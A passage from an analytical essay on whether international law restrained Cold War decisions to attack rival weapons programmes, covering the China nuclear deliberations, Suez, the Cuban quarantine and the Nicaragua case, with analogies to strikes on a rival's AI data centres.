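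Johnson ruled out any open attack without a political justification, because the drawbacks of a mere "power play" would be too great, even with Soviet help. One of the two justifications he considered was Chinese aggression, by which he meant a major attack across a border, for instance on Taiwan or India. Support for guerrillas in South-East Asia would not be enough. This distinction is close to the Charter's distinction between an armed attack and lesser uses of force, although he presented it as a political judgement.

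The other justification was disarmament. The United States could negotiate treaties under which no new state was entitled to the bomb, and then claim to be enforcing them. Johnson thought France would probably refuse to join and that the Soviet Union would not join without France. In the study's clearest reference to law, he wrote that even if every state agreed to economic sanctions against violators, a wide "logical, legal and political gap" would remain between that agreement and a unilateral American attack. He thought an agreement on sanctions might even strengthen the presumption against military force.

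Johnson concluded that covert action was the most politically feasible option. About a hundred men from Taiwan might overwhelm the guards at one plant and wreck key equipment before dying. The political consequences could be minor if China chose not to react strongly. Johnson still preferred to reserve such a raid for responding to Chinese aggression, because few people would believe that Taiwan had acted without American approval.

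In August 1964, satellite photographs showed a tower for a Chinese nuclear test. On 15 September Bundy, Secretary of State Dean Rusk, Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara and John McCone, the head of the CIA, agreed that they preferred letting China test to taking "unprovoked unilateral U.S. military action". They would consider attacking China's nuclear sites if the United States and China were already fighting. They also wanted to ask Moscow again about joint action, possibly including a preventive attack. President Johnson approved the same day. Ten days later Dobrynin told Bundy that Chinese weapons were of no importance to either superpower, and on 16 October China exploded its first bomb.

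Burr and Richelson attribute the decision mainly to the President's determination to avoid a war with China, the Soviet refusal to help and a less alarming view of the threat. The President was also weeks away from an election in which he was campaigning as the candidate of peace. The bomb confirmed Robert Johnson's doubts about intelligence. American analysts had expected it to use plutonium from a reactor they thought they had found at Baotou, but it used uranium enriched at Lanzhou, in a plant they believed was unfinished. A raid on Baotou alone would therefore have left the source of the bomb's fuel untouched.

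The word "unprovoked" suggests that the advisers cared about the line between self-defence and aggression, but two of their preferences show that legality had little independent weight. They found a secret raid more attractive than an open one because they might escape the blame, although both were equally unlawful. They were also willing to explore a joint attack with the Soviet Union because Soviet support would reduce the danger, although such an attack would have broken the Charter unless the Security Council authorised it. Officials' repeated concern for justification offers the beginnings of an argument that law was a restraint, because they expected other countries to judge an attack, partly by standards drawn from the Charter. Taiwan still held China's UN seat, so a veto by Beijing played no part in the calculation. The Charter nevertheless protected mainland China, because Article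 2(4) covers force against "any state".

There is also little sign of the process that Koh describes, in which government lawyers stop or reshape a plan. The covering note to Robert Johnson's study lists the offices at the meeting that reviewed it, including the CIA, the Joint Chiefs and the arms control agency, but it does not list the State Department's Legal Adviser. When George Rathjens of the arms control agency criticised the study late in 1964, he disputed its weighing of advantages and disadvantages, arguing that Johnson had underestimated the threat and the value of discouraging other countries from building bombs.

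### The Soviet soundings of 1969

By 1969 the two superpowers had exchanged positions. Soviet and Chinese troops had fought along their border since March. On 18 August Boris Davydov, a Soviet embassy official in Washington, asked William Stearman of the State Department over lunch what the United States would do if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Stearman did not encourage him. On 5 September Elliot Richardson, the department's second-ranking official, said in a speech that the United States would not exploit the quarrel, but would be deeply concerned if it escalated into "a massive breach of international peace and security".

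That phrase echoes the Charter and is the only trace of law in the public reply. In private, President Nixon gave a different reason. According to the memoirs of Henry Kissinger, his national security adviser, Nixon told colleagues in August that it would be against American interests for the Soviet Union to smash China. Burr and Richelson note one writer's contrary argument, that Nixon seriously considered tacitly supporting a Soviet attack. Some officials had seen an advantage in a stronger China years before. In an October 1963 paper that Burr published, Helmut Sonnenfeldt of the State Department suggested that a modest Chinese arsenal could serve American interests if it threatened the Soviet Union and could not reach the United States.

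Historians know much less about why Moscow did not attack. China had tested a hydrogen bomb in 1967, so an attack that missed some weapons could have brought nuclear retaliation, and the Soviet army might have faced a long war against the world's most populous country. The threat may also have been a bluff. The Soviet and Chinese premiers met at Beijing airport on 11 September 1969, and border talks opened in October. If fear of an attack helped persuade China to negotiate, the Soviet Union benefited from an unlawful threat without carrying it out.

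In 1963 and 1964 Washington proposed joint action against China's nuclear programme and Moscow refused. In 1969 Moscow raised the possibility and Washington discouraged it. This reversal is hard to explain if the law decided these cases, because the Charter's rule on force was the same throughout, while the value of a nuclear China to each superpower had changed. Goldsmith and Posner's theory predicts this pattern.

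### What a wider set of cases can show

Three episodes are a small sample, and all ended without an attack. For *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps assembled a dataset of occasions between 1941 and 2000 when a state attacked another's nuclear programme or seriously considered doing so. They compared these with the much larger number of cases in which a state could have considered an attack and apparently did not. Each case was a pair of states in a given year, one the potential attacker and the other the potential target.

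Fuhrmann and Kreps found that the risk was higher when the two states had fought each other before, when the state seeking the bomb was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. They treat all three as signs of how threatening the attacker would find the other state's bomb. The United States and China fit this description well in 1963, having fought each other in Korea a decade earlier.

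The dataset is good for identifying which governments will be tempted to attack, but poorly suited to measuring the effect of law. Since 1945 the same ban has applied to nearly every pair of states, so there is no comparable group of states without it. Counting the attacks that governments considered and dropped doesn't isolate the law's effect either, because a government may drop a plan for any of the reasons in Robert Johnson's study. Such counts also depend on access to records, so a democracy that opens its archives will appear to have considered more attacks than a dictatorship that keeps them shut.

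The attacks that did happen are more suggestive, because they mostly came during wars. Iran bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in September 1980, days after Iraq had invaded. Iraq repeatedly bombed an unfinished Iranian reactor at Bushehr later in that war, and the United States struck Iraqi nuclear sites during the Gulf War of 1991. Israel's raid on Osirak in 1981 is the best-known exception. Governments seem to find such attacks easier once a war is under way, as President Johnson's advisers did in principle. Law could explain part of this, because a state already fighting in self-defence needs no new justification. The risk of retaliation could also explain part of it, because an enemy that is already fighting has less retaliation left to threaten.

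### Whether morality did the work credited to law

If law was so faint in the early American records, a moral norm may have supplied the restraint that lawyers attribute to the Charter. The three main documents differ in how they treat each reason:

| Reason | National Security Council, 1950 | Eisenhower, 1954 | Robert Johnson, 1964 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retaliation or wider war | Soviet forces could take most of Eurasia | Cities in ruins | China might attack Taiwan |
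| Doubtful effect | Bombing would not make Moscow surrender | War would bring the disaster it was meant to avert | Delay of four or five years at best |
| Opinion abroad | Europeans would doubt that the war was just | "Political" reasons, without detail | Others would see the attack as provocative and racist |
| Moral repugnance | A major reason | Named only when a reporter pressed him | Not a separate reason |
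| Law | Not named as a reason | Not named | One reference to a "legal" gap |

Moral repugnance explains American restraint in 1950 better than law does, as Silverstone argues. By 1964 moral objections had almost disappeared from the debate. Kennedy's recorded objections to the commando raid were practical, and nobody in the documents seems troubled that an "accidental drop" would be a surprise attack in peacetime. Scale probably explains the change. The 1950 plan meant dropping atomic bombs on Soviet cities and fighting a war across Europe, whereas the raids considered in 1963 and 1964 would have hit a few remote plants. Americans may have felt a strong norm against starting a general war but a much weaker one against striking first.

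Law arguably also contributed to the restraint credited to morality. At Nuremberg, a few years before the 1950 review, the United States had helped to prosecute German leaders for planning and waging aggressive war. Seeing their government treat aggression as a crime may have shaped Americans' repugnance at a surprise attack in 1950. The exceptions that officials allowed also roughly match those in law: an imminent attack in 1950, and major aggression or existing hostilities in 1964. But officials could have reached the same exceptions without knowing the UN Charter, since allies and voters forgive a response to an attack more readily than an unprovoked attack.

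A strike on a rival's data centres would resemble the raids planned against China more than an atomic war on the Soviet Union. It might kill few people and could be partly deniable, so the revulsion recorded in 1950 would be a weak safeguard. Officials decided against striking China in 1964 mostly because a raid risked a wider war and would have delayed the nuclear programme by only a few years. Those reasons were sufficient without the law, so the files cannot show whether the law would have stopped a raid that officials expected to be low-risk and certain to work.

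## Government lawyers in the Suez and Cuban missile crises

There is little sign that the American officials who considered attacking China's nuclear plants asked lawyers for advice, so that case cannot show whether advice would have mattered. Two other Cold War decisions allow a rough comparison. In 1956 the British prime minister, Anthony Eden, kept the government's lawyers out of the decision to attack Egypt. In 1962 President Kennedy's advisers listened to lawyers before he chose a naval blockade over an air strike on Soviet missiles in Cuba. The Cuban decision resembles one about a strike on AI because the missiles were not yet ready, and some advisers thought they had only days left to destroy them.

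### The advice Eden avoided

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, nationalised the Suez Canal Company in July 1956. Its main owners were the British government and French investors, and much of Western Europe's oil came through the canal. British ministers knew their legal position was weak. The Cabinet minutes quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Suez Crisis* record that the company was Egyptian and that Nasser intended to pay shareholders the market price. Ministers agreed to base their case on "wider international grounds".

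*The Suez file* (2016), a series on the British legal blog Head of Legal, reproduces the papers of the Attorney General, Sir Reginald Manningham-Buller. In a draft memorandum in October 1956, he and his deputy, the Solicitor General, advised that even a threat of force would breach the UN Charter, because Egypt had made no armed attack and had not forcibly denied Britain its rights.

Some in London hoped that Britain could take the Suez dispute to the Security Council, watch it fail to act, and then claim to have tried everything. Sir Gerald Fitzmaurice, the Foreign Office's senior legal adviser, rejected this argument. He complained, in a passage quoted by Times Higher Education, that people in Britain would not accept that the Council existed to prevent or stop wars rather than to do justice between nations.

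Lord Kilmuir, the Lord Chancellor, gave Eden an opinion that suited him better. Kilmuir accepted that Egypt had neither used nor threatened unlawful force, but argued that states could not be left powerless when a veto stopped the Security Council from righting a wrong. He also said that Egypt had acknowledged the canal's international character in an 1888 convention. According to the blog Head of Legal, someone in the Attorney General's office wrote in the margin that Egypt was not a party to that convention.

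Anthony Nutting, a Foreign Office minister who resigned over Suez, later recalled Eden telling him to keep Fitzmaurice out of the matter because lawyers always opposed doing anything. In late October, Britain, France and Israel secretly agreed that Israel would invade Egypt, giving the other two a pretext to order both armies away from the canal and attack Egypt when it refused. On 1 November, after British bombing had begun, Manningham-Buller complained to the Foreign Secretary that everyone would assume he had advised on the legality of the attack. "In fact we were not consulted," he wrote, in a letter published by Head of Legal.

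That evening Kilmuir told the House of Lords that Britain was defending its citizens in Egypt from an imminent threat. Manningham-Buller had written the same day to R. A. Butler, who was due to speak for the government in the Commons, saying that he knew of no Egyptian threat to British citizens there. Fitzmaurice reported on 6 November that the Foreign Office lawyers also saw no legal justification for the attack. He is also the source for a report, cited by Head of Legal, that Manningham-Buller and the Solicitor General "seriously considered" resigning. They stayed and their disagreement remained private, though a public resignation might have done Eden more damage than any memorandum.

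### The pressure on sterling

Israel invaded Egypt on 29 October. The next day Britain and France vetoed an American resolution in the Security Council calling for Israel to withdraw and other states to refrain from force. The Council then sent the matter to the General Assembly under the Uniting for Peace resolution, and on 2 November the Assembly called for a ceasefire. In memoirs quoted by History Learning Site, Eden complained that the United States had led the Assembly against Britain and its partners. British and French troops began landing on 5 November.

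The veto had blocked any order from the Council, but Britain was running short of dollars because investors were selling sterling and the Bank of England was spending its reserves to hold the exchange rate. Britain needed to borrow from the International Monetary Fund (IMF), but the United States refused to support a loan without a ceasefire. Harold Macmillan, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, had been one of the keenest supporters of the attack but now urged the Cabinet to stop. Eden ordered a ceasefire from midnight on 6 November. The United States kept up the pressure until Britain agreed to withdraw in December, and the IMF then made about $1.3 billion available.

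President Eisenhower explained his opposition to the Suez invasion partly in legal terms. He told Americans on 31 October that there could be no law if they applied one code of conduct to their opponents and another to their friends. The French sociologist Raymond Aron recalled in *International Law* (1962) that several American friends had been delighted to see their President put law above friendship.

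Eisenhower also had self-interested reasons to oppose the attack. He feared it would turn Arab governments towards the Soviet Union, and it distracted attention from the Soviet invasion of Hungary. His allies had also deceived him days before an election. His concern for law was selective, since two years earlier his administration had helped overthrow the government of Guatemala.

American interest therefore explains the pressure better than the invasion's illegality does, although the illegality probably made the pressure easier to apply. If Egypt had attacked British troops first, Eisenhower would have found it much harder to justify punishing his closest ally, and the Assembly would have been less united. Keightley, the British commander, drew a similar lesson in *Lessons from Suez* (1957), where he called world opinion "an absolute principle of war" and said that the planners had warned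 the government about it throughout.

The pressure also depended on Britain's financial weakness. Neither the United States nor China now relies on a single foreign government to defend its currency, so neither would be exposed in the same way if it struck a rival's data centres.

### Legal advice before the missiles were found

American lawyers were working on Cuba before anyone in Washington knew that Soviet nuclear missiles were there. In January 1961 the Justice Department (1961) advised that a blockade was ordinarily lawful only in a state of war. Norbert Schlei, who headed its Office of Legal Counsel, addressed missile bases directly in the department's *Authority Under International Law to Take Action* (1962), dated 30 August.

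Schlei quoted former Secretary of State Elihu Root's view that a state may prevent "a condition of affairs in which it will be too late to protect itself". The argument for striking an AI system before it is finished uses the same reasoning about timing. But Schlei did not think this reasoning would normally justify attacking a missile base. He wrote that preventive action would ordinarily be unlawful without evidence that an attack was imminent.

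Schlei avoided that conclusion by treating the Americas as a special case. Since the Monroe Doctrine of 1823, the United States had claimed a right to keep outside powers from gaining control of territory in the region. He argued that long acceptance of this claim had created a looser regional law of self-defence, but that the United States should go to collective bodies first if it had time. He admitted in his covering note that the memorandum had "some of the tone of a brief" and gave little space to counter-arguments.

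Abram Chayes, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, was more doubtful in September. *Towards 'world support' and 'the ultimate judgment of history'* (Colman, 2019) describes a paper in which Chayes pointed out that the United States was not at war with Cuba, so it had no wartime right to stop other countries' ships. The Organization of American States (OAS) could approve a blockade by a two-thirds vote, but Chayes thought this would count as enforcement action and need authorisation from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union would veto it.

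### The choice between an air strike and a blockade

On 16 October Kennedy learned that spy-plane photographs showed missile sites under construction. Chayes told WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that Kennedy's first reaction was that the United States would have to take them out. A group of advisers known as ExComm compared an air strike with a blockade, and by the evening of 18 October Kennedy seemed to be leaning towards the blockade. Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow, advised having a good legal argument because the Soviets took such things seriously. Chayes was abroad, so his deputy, Leonard Meeker, worked through the night to prepare one.

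Teaching American History's *Record of Meeting During the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1962) contains Meeker's notes of the next day's discussion. Secretary of State Rusk was about to call on Meeker when Robert Kennedy, the Attorney General and the President's brother, signalled for his deputy, Nicholas Katzenbach, to speak first. Katzenbach said self-defence could justify American action. Meeker agreed with much of his analysis but said the missiles did not amount to an armed attack on any country. Meeker proposed a "defensive quarantine" approved by the OAS under the Rio Treaty, the region's defence pact.

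Edwin Martin, the State Department's head of Latin American affairs, expected to get 14 votes at once and perhaps 17 to 19 within a day. Robert Kennedy worried that a failed vote would leave the President in an impossible position.

An unsigned memorandum of the same date, which Meeker may have written, connected the legal argument to the choice between a blockade and an assault. The Office of Legal Counsel's *Legal and Practical Consequences of a Blockade of Cuba* (1962) called self-defence a "difficult" argument. It was easier to argue that the United States was acting in an emergency on behalf of the OAS and would promptly seek its approval. That argument suited a blockade, which the navy could lift if the OAS refused, but it would be hard to maintain for an irreversible assault.

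Several advisers still wanted an air strike. McGeorge Bundy said that a blockade would not remove the missiles. General Maxwell Taylor, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, warned that the missiles would be operational within days, so it was "now or never". Dean Acheson, President Truman's Secretary of State, also favoured bombing. He agreed with Katzenbach that self-defence was enough, and rejected any requirement of OAS approval.

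Robert Kennedy replied with a moral argument, comparing a surprise attack to Pearl Harbor and pointing out that it would kill thousands of Cubans and many Russians. Rusk wanted a first step that would give both governments time to draw back from nuclear war. In the afternoon McNamara, who preferred a blockade, said that an air strike could still follow if the blockade failed. By evening Robert Kennedy firmly favoured starting with a blockade, and the President announced one on 22 October.

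Robert Kennedy had shown little patience with Meeker's advice that a blockade was lawful if the OAS approved it. "That's all political; it's not legal," he answered. As he left the room, he told Katzenbach, half jokingly, "Remember now, you're working for me."

### The quarantine and the decision not to plead self-defence

The administration called the operation a "quarantine" because a blockade implied a state of war. Colman reports rival claims about who chose the word, and notes that it also recalled Franklin Roosevelt's 1937 call to quarantine aggressors and avoided a comparison with the Soviet blockade of Berlin. The operation did differ partly from a blockade, because the navy would turn back only ships carrying offensive weapons. But the navy would also stop ships of countries that had no part in the dispute. Richard Gardner, at the American mission to the UN, privately objected that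 a new name could not make a blockade lawful.

The administration did not seek the UN's permission. The Soviet Union would have vetoed it in the Security Council, and American officials doubted they could win a large enough majority in the General Assembly. They went to the OAS on 23 October, and it backed the quarantine unanimously. Chayes told WGBH that he ran three blocks to the White House with the resolution, and that the President signed the order letting the navy intercept ships only after he arrived.

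President Kennedy wanted the Organization of American States (OAS) to vote for the blockade of Cuba, but he was prepared to act without its approval. Colman cites a recording from 22 October 1962 in which Kennedy told congressional leaders that, if the OAS refused, the United States would have to impose an illegal blockade.

The administration left Article 51 out of its formal case even though many American lawyers thought self-defence was the better argument. Chayes gave two reasons. If Soviet missiles in Cuba were an armed attack on the United States, American missiles in Turkey might be an armed attack on the Soviet Union. A plea of self-defence would also have suggested that each nation could decide such questions for itself. The American lawyer Brunson MacChesney (1963) thought this caution was a mistake. He argued that states fearing for their survival would act anyway, so an overly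 strict rule would only put their actions outside the law.

Chayes had the stronger argument. If the United States had treated the arrival of a dangerous weapon as an armed attack, later governments could have cited the precedent against any rival with a threatening technology. But the OAS argument was also risky. Meeker argued that because the OAS had only recommended force, its vote was not "enforcement action" and did not need the Security Council's authorisation. One State Department official feared that the Soviet Union would use the same reasoning to send the Warsaw Pact against an Eastern European country trying to break away.

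Friendly governments had similar doubts. Manningham-Buller, now Lord Dilhorne and Lord Chancellor, reported that British government lawyers did not accept the quarantine as a peacetime blockade. He also questioned whether the United States could claim that the threat was imminent, because its action "appears to be designed to prevent the threat becoming imminent". Australian officials noticed that the Soviet Union could use the American argument to justify blockading American weapons in Australia. Both governments still supported the United States. Macmillan, by then prime minister, told Parliament that this was no time for the "niceties of international law".

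Allied support for the quarantine of Cuba in 1962 makes it harder to argue that Britain came under pressure in 1956 because its attack on Egypt was illegal. British lawyers doubted the legality of both operations, but only the one that the United States opposed led to financial punishment. The comparison is imperfect because the attack on Egypt was far more violent than the quarantine, and no regional body had voted for it.

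### Chayes, Acheson and the fear of escalation

Chayes claimed that legal advice had narrowed the President's options, because going to the Organization of American States first would have given away the surprise that an air strike or invasion needed. Advising him to do so was therefore "tantamount" to advising against both. In April 1963, Chayes and Acheson spoke on the same panel at the American Society of International Law (1963). Acheson replied that the survival of states is not a matter of law, and that judging the response to a challenge to that survival by legal rules was pointless.

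Acheson's position assumes that survival was at stake, which is doubtful. One American analysis estimated that the missiles in Cuba would increase the first salvo the Soviet Union could fire at the continental United States by more than 40 per cent. But McNamara thought they left the military balance unchanged, and the President also worried about looking weak before the congressional elections. If leaders may set the law aside whenever they believe survival is in danger, the exception will cover any rival project that frightens them enough, including one to build a superintelligence.

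Other critics doubted that the lawyers had much effect even on this decision. Bauer (2018), a former White House Counsel to President Obama, argues in *The National Security Lawyer, In Crisis* that the policy came first and the law afterwards. He cites the political scientist William Gerberding, who admired Kennedy's decision but dismissed the legal case for it as "compensatory legalizing". Bauer accepts, however, that Meeker had reached his legal conclusion by 18 October, before the President's announcement.

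Fear of escalation explains the outcome of the missile crisis better than law does. Chayes himself said that the remote possibility of a few Soviet missiles hitting the United States constrained the President most. According to Colman, historians agree that Khrushchev gave way because Soviet forces were weak in the Caribbean and the crisis could have become a catastrophe. Chayes called the American decision "over-determined", meaning it had more than enough causes, and recalled that advisers on each side used whatever arguments helped them. Meeker's record contains no instance of anyone changing sides because of a legal point.

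The lawyers' influence is clearer in how the administration carried out the blockade. It delayed the blockade by about a day to win Latin American votes, although officials feared leaks and knew the missiles were nearly ready. It also held back the navy's orders until the vote. This partly supports Koh's theory that legal procedure can alter a plan. Hurd's idea of law as a licence also fits, because the vote helped the United States present a doubtful use of force as a regional decision.

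### When legal advisers have influence

*International Law in Crisis* (Scharf 2009) describes a meeting Scharf held with the ten living former State Department Legal Advisers to discuss how international law had affected American policy in crises. Their recollections appeared in a book he wrote with Paul Williams. Lawyers have a reason to remember their advice as important, so such accounts need checking against records from the time. Scharf's main case study, the treatment of detainees after the September 2001 attacks, resembles Suez in one respect, because Justice Department lawyers wrote secret opinions allowing harsh interrogation and kept them from the State Department's Legal Adviser.

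Legal advisers need to be involved early. Meeker gave his advice before the decision was made, and could draw on legal work done weeks earlier. When Manningham-Buller wrote his letters of 1 November, British aircraft were already bombing Egypt, so he could only help to defend the attack, stay silent or resign.

Government lawyers also need enough independence to give unwelcome advice. This independence is hard to maintain when the same lawyers must later defend the policy, as Chayes did after doubting in September that a blockade would be legal. Bauer thinks a resourceful lawyer can nearly always make a credible case for what a president wants in a crisis, and would require the government to publish its legal reasoning and disclose who gave the advice. During the Suez crisis, Eden got the legal support he wanted from Kilmuir, and critics later raised similar concerns about the British advice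 on Iraq.

Lawyers have a better chance of being heard when a decision is slower, but Suez shows that time is not enough. Eden used the three months between the nationalisation of the canal and the attack to avoid the lawyers who disagreed with him, while ExComm heard from lawyers despite having less than a week.

Kennedy listened to his lawyers partly because he needed Latin American votes and European support, and Macmillan asked him for "the best legal case" to use at the UN. Eden needed American support just as badly, but wrongly assumed he could count on it. This reason for listening to lawyers would be weakest in a covert attack on a rival's AI project, because a government trying to hide its involvement would not ask its allies to approve the operation.

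## Nicaragua's court case against the United States

In early 1984 the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly mined Nicaraguan ports. Nicaragua sued the United States in the International Court of Justice and won, but the United States refused to comply. The mining resembles sabotage of an AI project more closely than an invasion does, because the CIA hid its role and wanted to damage facilities without taking territory.

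### The Contras and the mines

In July 1979 the Sandinistas, a left-wing movement, overthrew Nicaragua's ruler, Anastasio Somoza. At first the United States gave the new government aid, but it ended the aid in 1981, accusing the Sandinistas of arming rebels in El Salvador. President Reagan then authorised the CIA to support the Contras, armed groups fighting the Sandinistas. According to press reports cited in the International Court of Justice's *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986), the Contras grew from about 500 fighters in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983.

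The CIA also ran its own attacks. It hired Latin Americans from outside Nicaragua, gave them speedboats and weapons, and directed them from a ship offshore. In October 1983 they destroyed five oil tanks at the port of Corinto. Early the next year they laid mines in or near three ports, and the United States did not warn shipping. Nicaragua said that the mines damaged Dutch, Panamanian, Soviet, Liberian and Japanese vessels. A former Contra leader testified that the CIA had told his group to claim responsibility for several of the attacks. In May 1984 Reagan told a television interviewer that Nicaraguan rebels had planted "homemade mines", weeks after senators had publicly discussed the CIA's role.

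### Two years in court

Nicaragua filed its case at the International Court of Justice on 9 April 1984. One of its lawyers was Abram Chayes, who had helped build the legal case for the quarantine of Cuba. Three days before the filing, the United States had announced that it would no longer accept the court's jurisdiction over Central American disputes. The court went ahead, and on 10 May it ordered the United States to stop any mine-laying while the case continued. In November the court decided by 11 votes to 5 that the two countries' standing declarations gave it jurisdiction. By 14 votes to 2, it found a second basis in their 1956 treaty of friendship and commerce.

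The United States withdrew from the proceedings in January 1985. A draft of its public explanation, in the Reagan Library's *Nicaragua's World Court Case/Nicaragua's ICJ Case*, called the conflict a political problem that no court could resolve. The drafters also refused to show secret intelligence to a court with two judges from the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact. They complained that only 43 of the UN's 159 members accepted the court's compulsory jurisdiction, and that 11 of the 16 judges came from countries that did not. This complaint had some force because a state that accepts the court's authority exposes itself to lawsuits that its rivals can avoid. But the United States had accepted those terms in 1946, when they served its interests.

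The draft proposed only to "clarify" that acceptance, but the *Department of State Letter and Statement concerning Termination of Acceptance* (1985) ended it. Nicaragua's case continued anyway, because a state cannot end a suit by withdrawing its consent after the suit is filed.

On 27 June 1986 the court rejected the American claim of self-defence by 12 votes to 3. It held that the United States had used force unlawfully and intervened in Nicaragua's affairs, and that it must stop and pay compensation. Nicaragua had asked for at least $370.2 million, but the court left the amount for later. The American judge, Stephen Schwebel, dissented from the main findings but agreed that the United States had broken the law by failing to warn ships about the mines.

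### Force that falls short of an armed attack

An American reservation prevented the court from applying the UN Charter directly, so it decided the case under customary law. It found that the ban on force also binds states as custom and does not depend on the Charter's arrangements for collective security. A great power therefore cannot argue that the ban lapses when the Security Council fails to enforce it. Sceptics such as Goldsmith and Posner would object to the court's evidence, which came largely from resolutions and declarations that states had supported and much less from their behaviour.

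The ruling's most influential part is the line it drew between an armed attack and lesser force. The court classified several acts under customary law:

| Act | Classification |
|---|---|
| Sending armed bands to attack on the scale of a regular army | Armed attack |
| Arming and training the Contras | Use of force and unlawful intervention |
| Giving the Contras money | Unlawful intervention, but not force |
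| Mining ports and attacking oil installations | Use of force; the court did not decide whether it was an armed attack |
| Cutting aid and imposing a trade embargo | Neither force nor unlawful intervention |
| Building up one's own armed forces | Lawful, unless the state has accepted a limit |

The court gave little reason for holding that arming rebels is not itself an armed attack, but there is a good practical one. Both superpowers armed rebels in many countries during the Cold War. If those shipments had counted as armed attacks, each one would have given the other side's allies a legal ground for open war.

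A government can do great harm through rebels or saboteurs without crossing the threshold of an armed attack. The court held that a third state may not use force in response to such acts. It did not decide whether the victim itself could use limited force, and mentioned only "proportionate counter-measures". If a great power's agents burned out the cooling system of a rival's data centre, and this was too minor to be an armed attack, the rival's allies could not lawfully respond with force, and the rival's own right to do so would be doubtful. This limit makes escalation less likely, but it also reduces the risk to a state that carries out small acts of sabotage.

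The United States has never accepted that gap. Harold Koh, then the State Department's Legal Adviser, said in a 2012 speech on cyber operations that the right of self-defence potentially applies against any illegal use of force. On that view, even minor sabotage of an American AI project could justify a necessary and proportionate military response.

The court held the United States responsible for the mining, even though outsiders laid the mines, because the CIA had paid and instructed them. It did not hold the United States responsible for killings and kidnappings by the Contras, because Nicaragua had not proved that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which they happened. By the same reasoning, a state that hired hackers and directed them against a rival's AI company would be responsible for the attack. If it only funded an independent group, it would be responsible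 for the funding, but perhaps not for the group's attacks.

The United States had also complained about Nicaragua's military build-up, and the court answered that no general rule limits a state's armaments. By the same reasoning, a state that trains a very powerful AI model breaks no general rule, even if the model has military uses. The court expressed no view on the disputed question of whether a state may use force in anticipatory self-defence against an imminent attack, because neither side had raised it.

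### Defending another state

The American plea was one of collective self-defence, which means using force to help another state that is under attack. The United States said it was protecting El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica from Nicaragua. The court required four things:

- The state receiving help must have suffered an armed attack.
- That state must have declared that it was attacked.
- It must have asked for help.
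- The help must be necessary and proportionate.

The court rejected the United States' claim of collective self-defense. Weapons had passed through Nicaragua to El Salvador's rebels until early 1981, but the court was not satisfied that the Nicaraguan government was responsible, and it held that supplying weapons was not an armed attack in any case. The court also knew of some cross-border raids into Honduras and Costa Rica, but neither country had asked the United States to defend it. El Salvador publicly described itself as the victim of an armed attack only in August 1984, about three years after the American operations began.

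The timing also undermined the claim of necessity. El Salvador's army had defeated the rebels' main offensive in January 1981, months before the United States acted against Nicaragua. The court considered the mining out of proportion to any help the rebels had received. It also noted that the United States had never sent the Security Council an Article 51 letter, although Washington had once treated another state's failure to report as a sign that a claim of self-defence was false.

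These requirements bar a great power from deciding on its own to defend another country. The United States could not lawfully strike a Chinese AI project on Japan's behalf just because American officials judged Japan to be in danger. Japan would have to make that judgement and ask for help, which would give it some control over a decision that could bring retaliation on its territory.

### The veto and the abandoned claim

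The United States did not comply. On 17 October 1986 Nicaragua's ambassador to the UN, Nora Astorga, asked for an emergency meeting of the Security Council (*Letter dated 17 October 1986 from the Permanent Representative of Nicaragua*). The next day Reagan signed a law giving the Contras new aid. The American representative defended the law before the Council and argued that the United States had never consented to the court's jurisdiction.

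On 28 October the United States vetoed the draft resolution in Security Council Report's *S/18428*, which called for full and immediate compliance with the Court's judgment. Eleven members voted for it. Britain and France, two of America's closest allies, abstained, as did Thailand. The UN General Assembly then made the same demand in *Judgment of the International Court of Justice of 27 June 1986* (1986), by 94 votes to 3 with 47 abstentions. It also noted that the United States was still financing military activities against Nicaragua after the judgment. The Assembly repeated its demand in a resolution of the same title (1987).

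The court never set the amount of compensation. Nicaraguans voted the Sandinistas out of office in 1990. The new government wanted good relations with Washington and American aid, and it withdrew the claim in September 1991. The United States had paid nothing under the judgment.

### What Congress did before the ruling

The mining caused trouble for Reagan at home, but almost all of it came before the court had decided anything. Omang and Oberdorfer (1984) reported in *Senate Votes, 84-12, To Condemn Mining Of Nicaraguan Ports* that on 10 April, the day after Nicaragua filed its case, the Republican-controlled Senate voted against funding the mining. The House followed by 281 votes to 111, according to NZPA-Reuter's *House urges end to mining*. Neither vote was binding, and Reagan said of the Senate's, "If it is not binding, I can live with it."

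The complaint was partly that the mining was illegal. Barry Goldwater, the conservative chairman of the Senate Intelligence Committee, told the CIA's director that it was "an act of war" and that he did not see how the government could explain it. But he was at least as angry that the CIA had not properly informed his committee. Senator Edward Kennedy had also proposed a resolution urging the administration to resume accepting the court's jurisdiction over Central America. Republican sources told Omang and Oberdorfer that Kennedy dropped it to get a vote on the mining. The Senate condemned the mining without urging the administration to accept the court's jurisdiction.

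Most senators did not object to the wider war either. Five days before condemning the mining, the Senate voted 51 to 44 to set aside a ban on covert aid to groups trying to overthrow Central American governments, according to the congressional database Voteview in *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 425* (1984). In June it voted 58 to 38 to set aside a ban on funding paramilitary operations in Nicaragua, according to Voteview's *98th Congress > Senate > Vote 512* (1984). A large majority opposed the mining, which was reckless and badly explained, but many of the same senators were willing to keep funding the Contras.

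The mining had probably stopped before the court ordered the United States on 10 May to end it. Papers Past's *Senate rejects mines money for Nicaraguan ports* recounts that American television networks, citing unnamed officials, said in April that the mining had ended for the time being and had always been meant to be brief. Nicaragua reported no further mining, which looks like American compliance, but the order probably had little to do with it. The order also called for respect for Nicaragua's sovereignty, but the United States went on supporting the Contras.

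The changes in Contra funding are even harder to credit to the court. Congress capped the money at $24 million for the 1984 fiscal year and cut off military aid from October 1984, before the court had decided it had jurisdiction. In 1985 Congress allowed $27 million for food, clothing and medicine. It then restored military aid in a $100 million package, which the House approved two days before the judgment and the Senate approved afterwards, in August. Military aid lapsed again in 1988, but by then Congress was reacting to a new Central American peace plan and to the Iran-Contra scandal, in which officials had secretly used profits from arms sales to Iran to fund the Contras.

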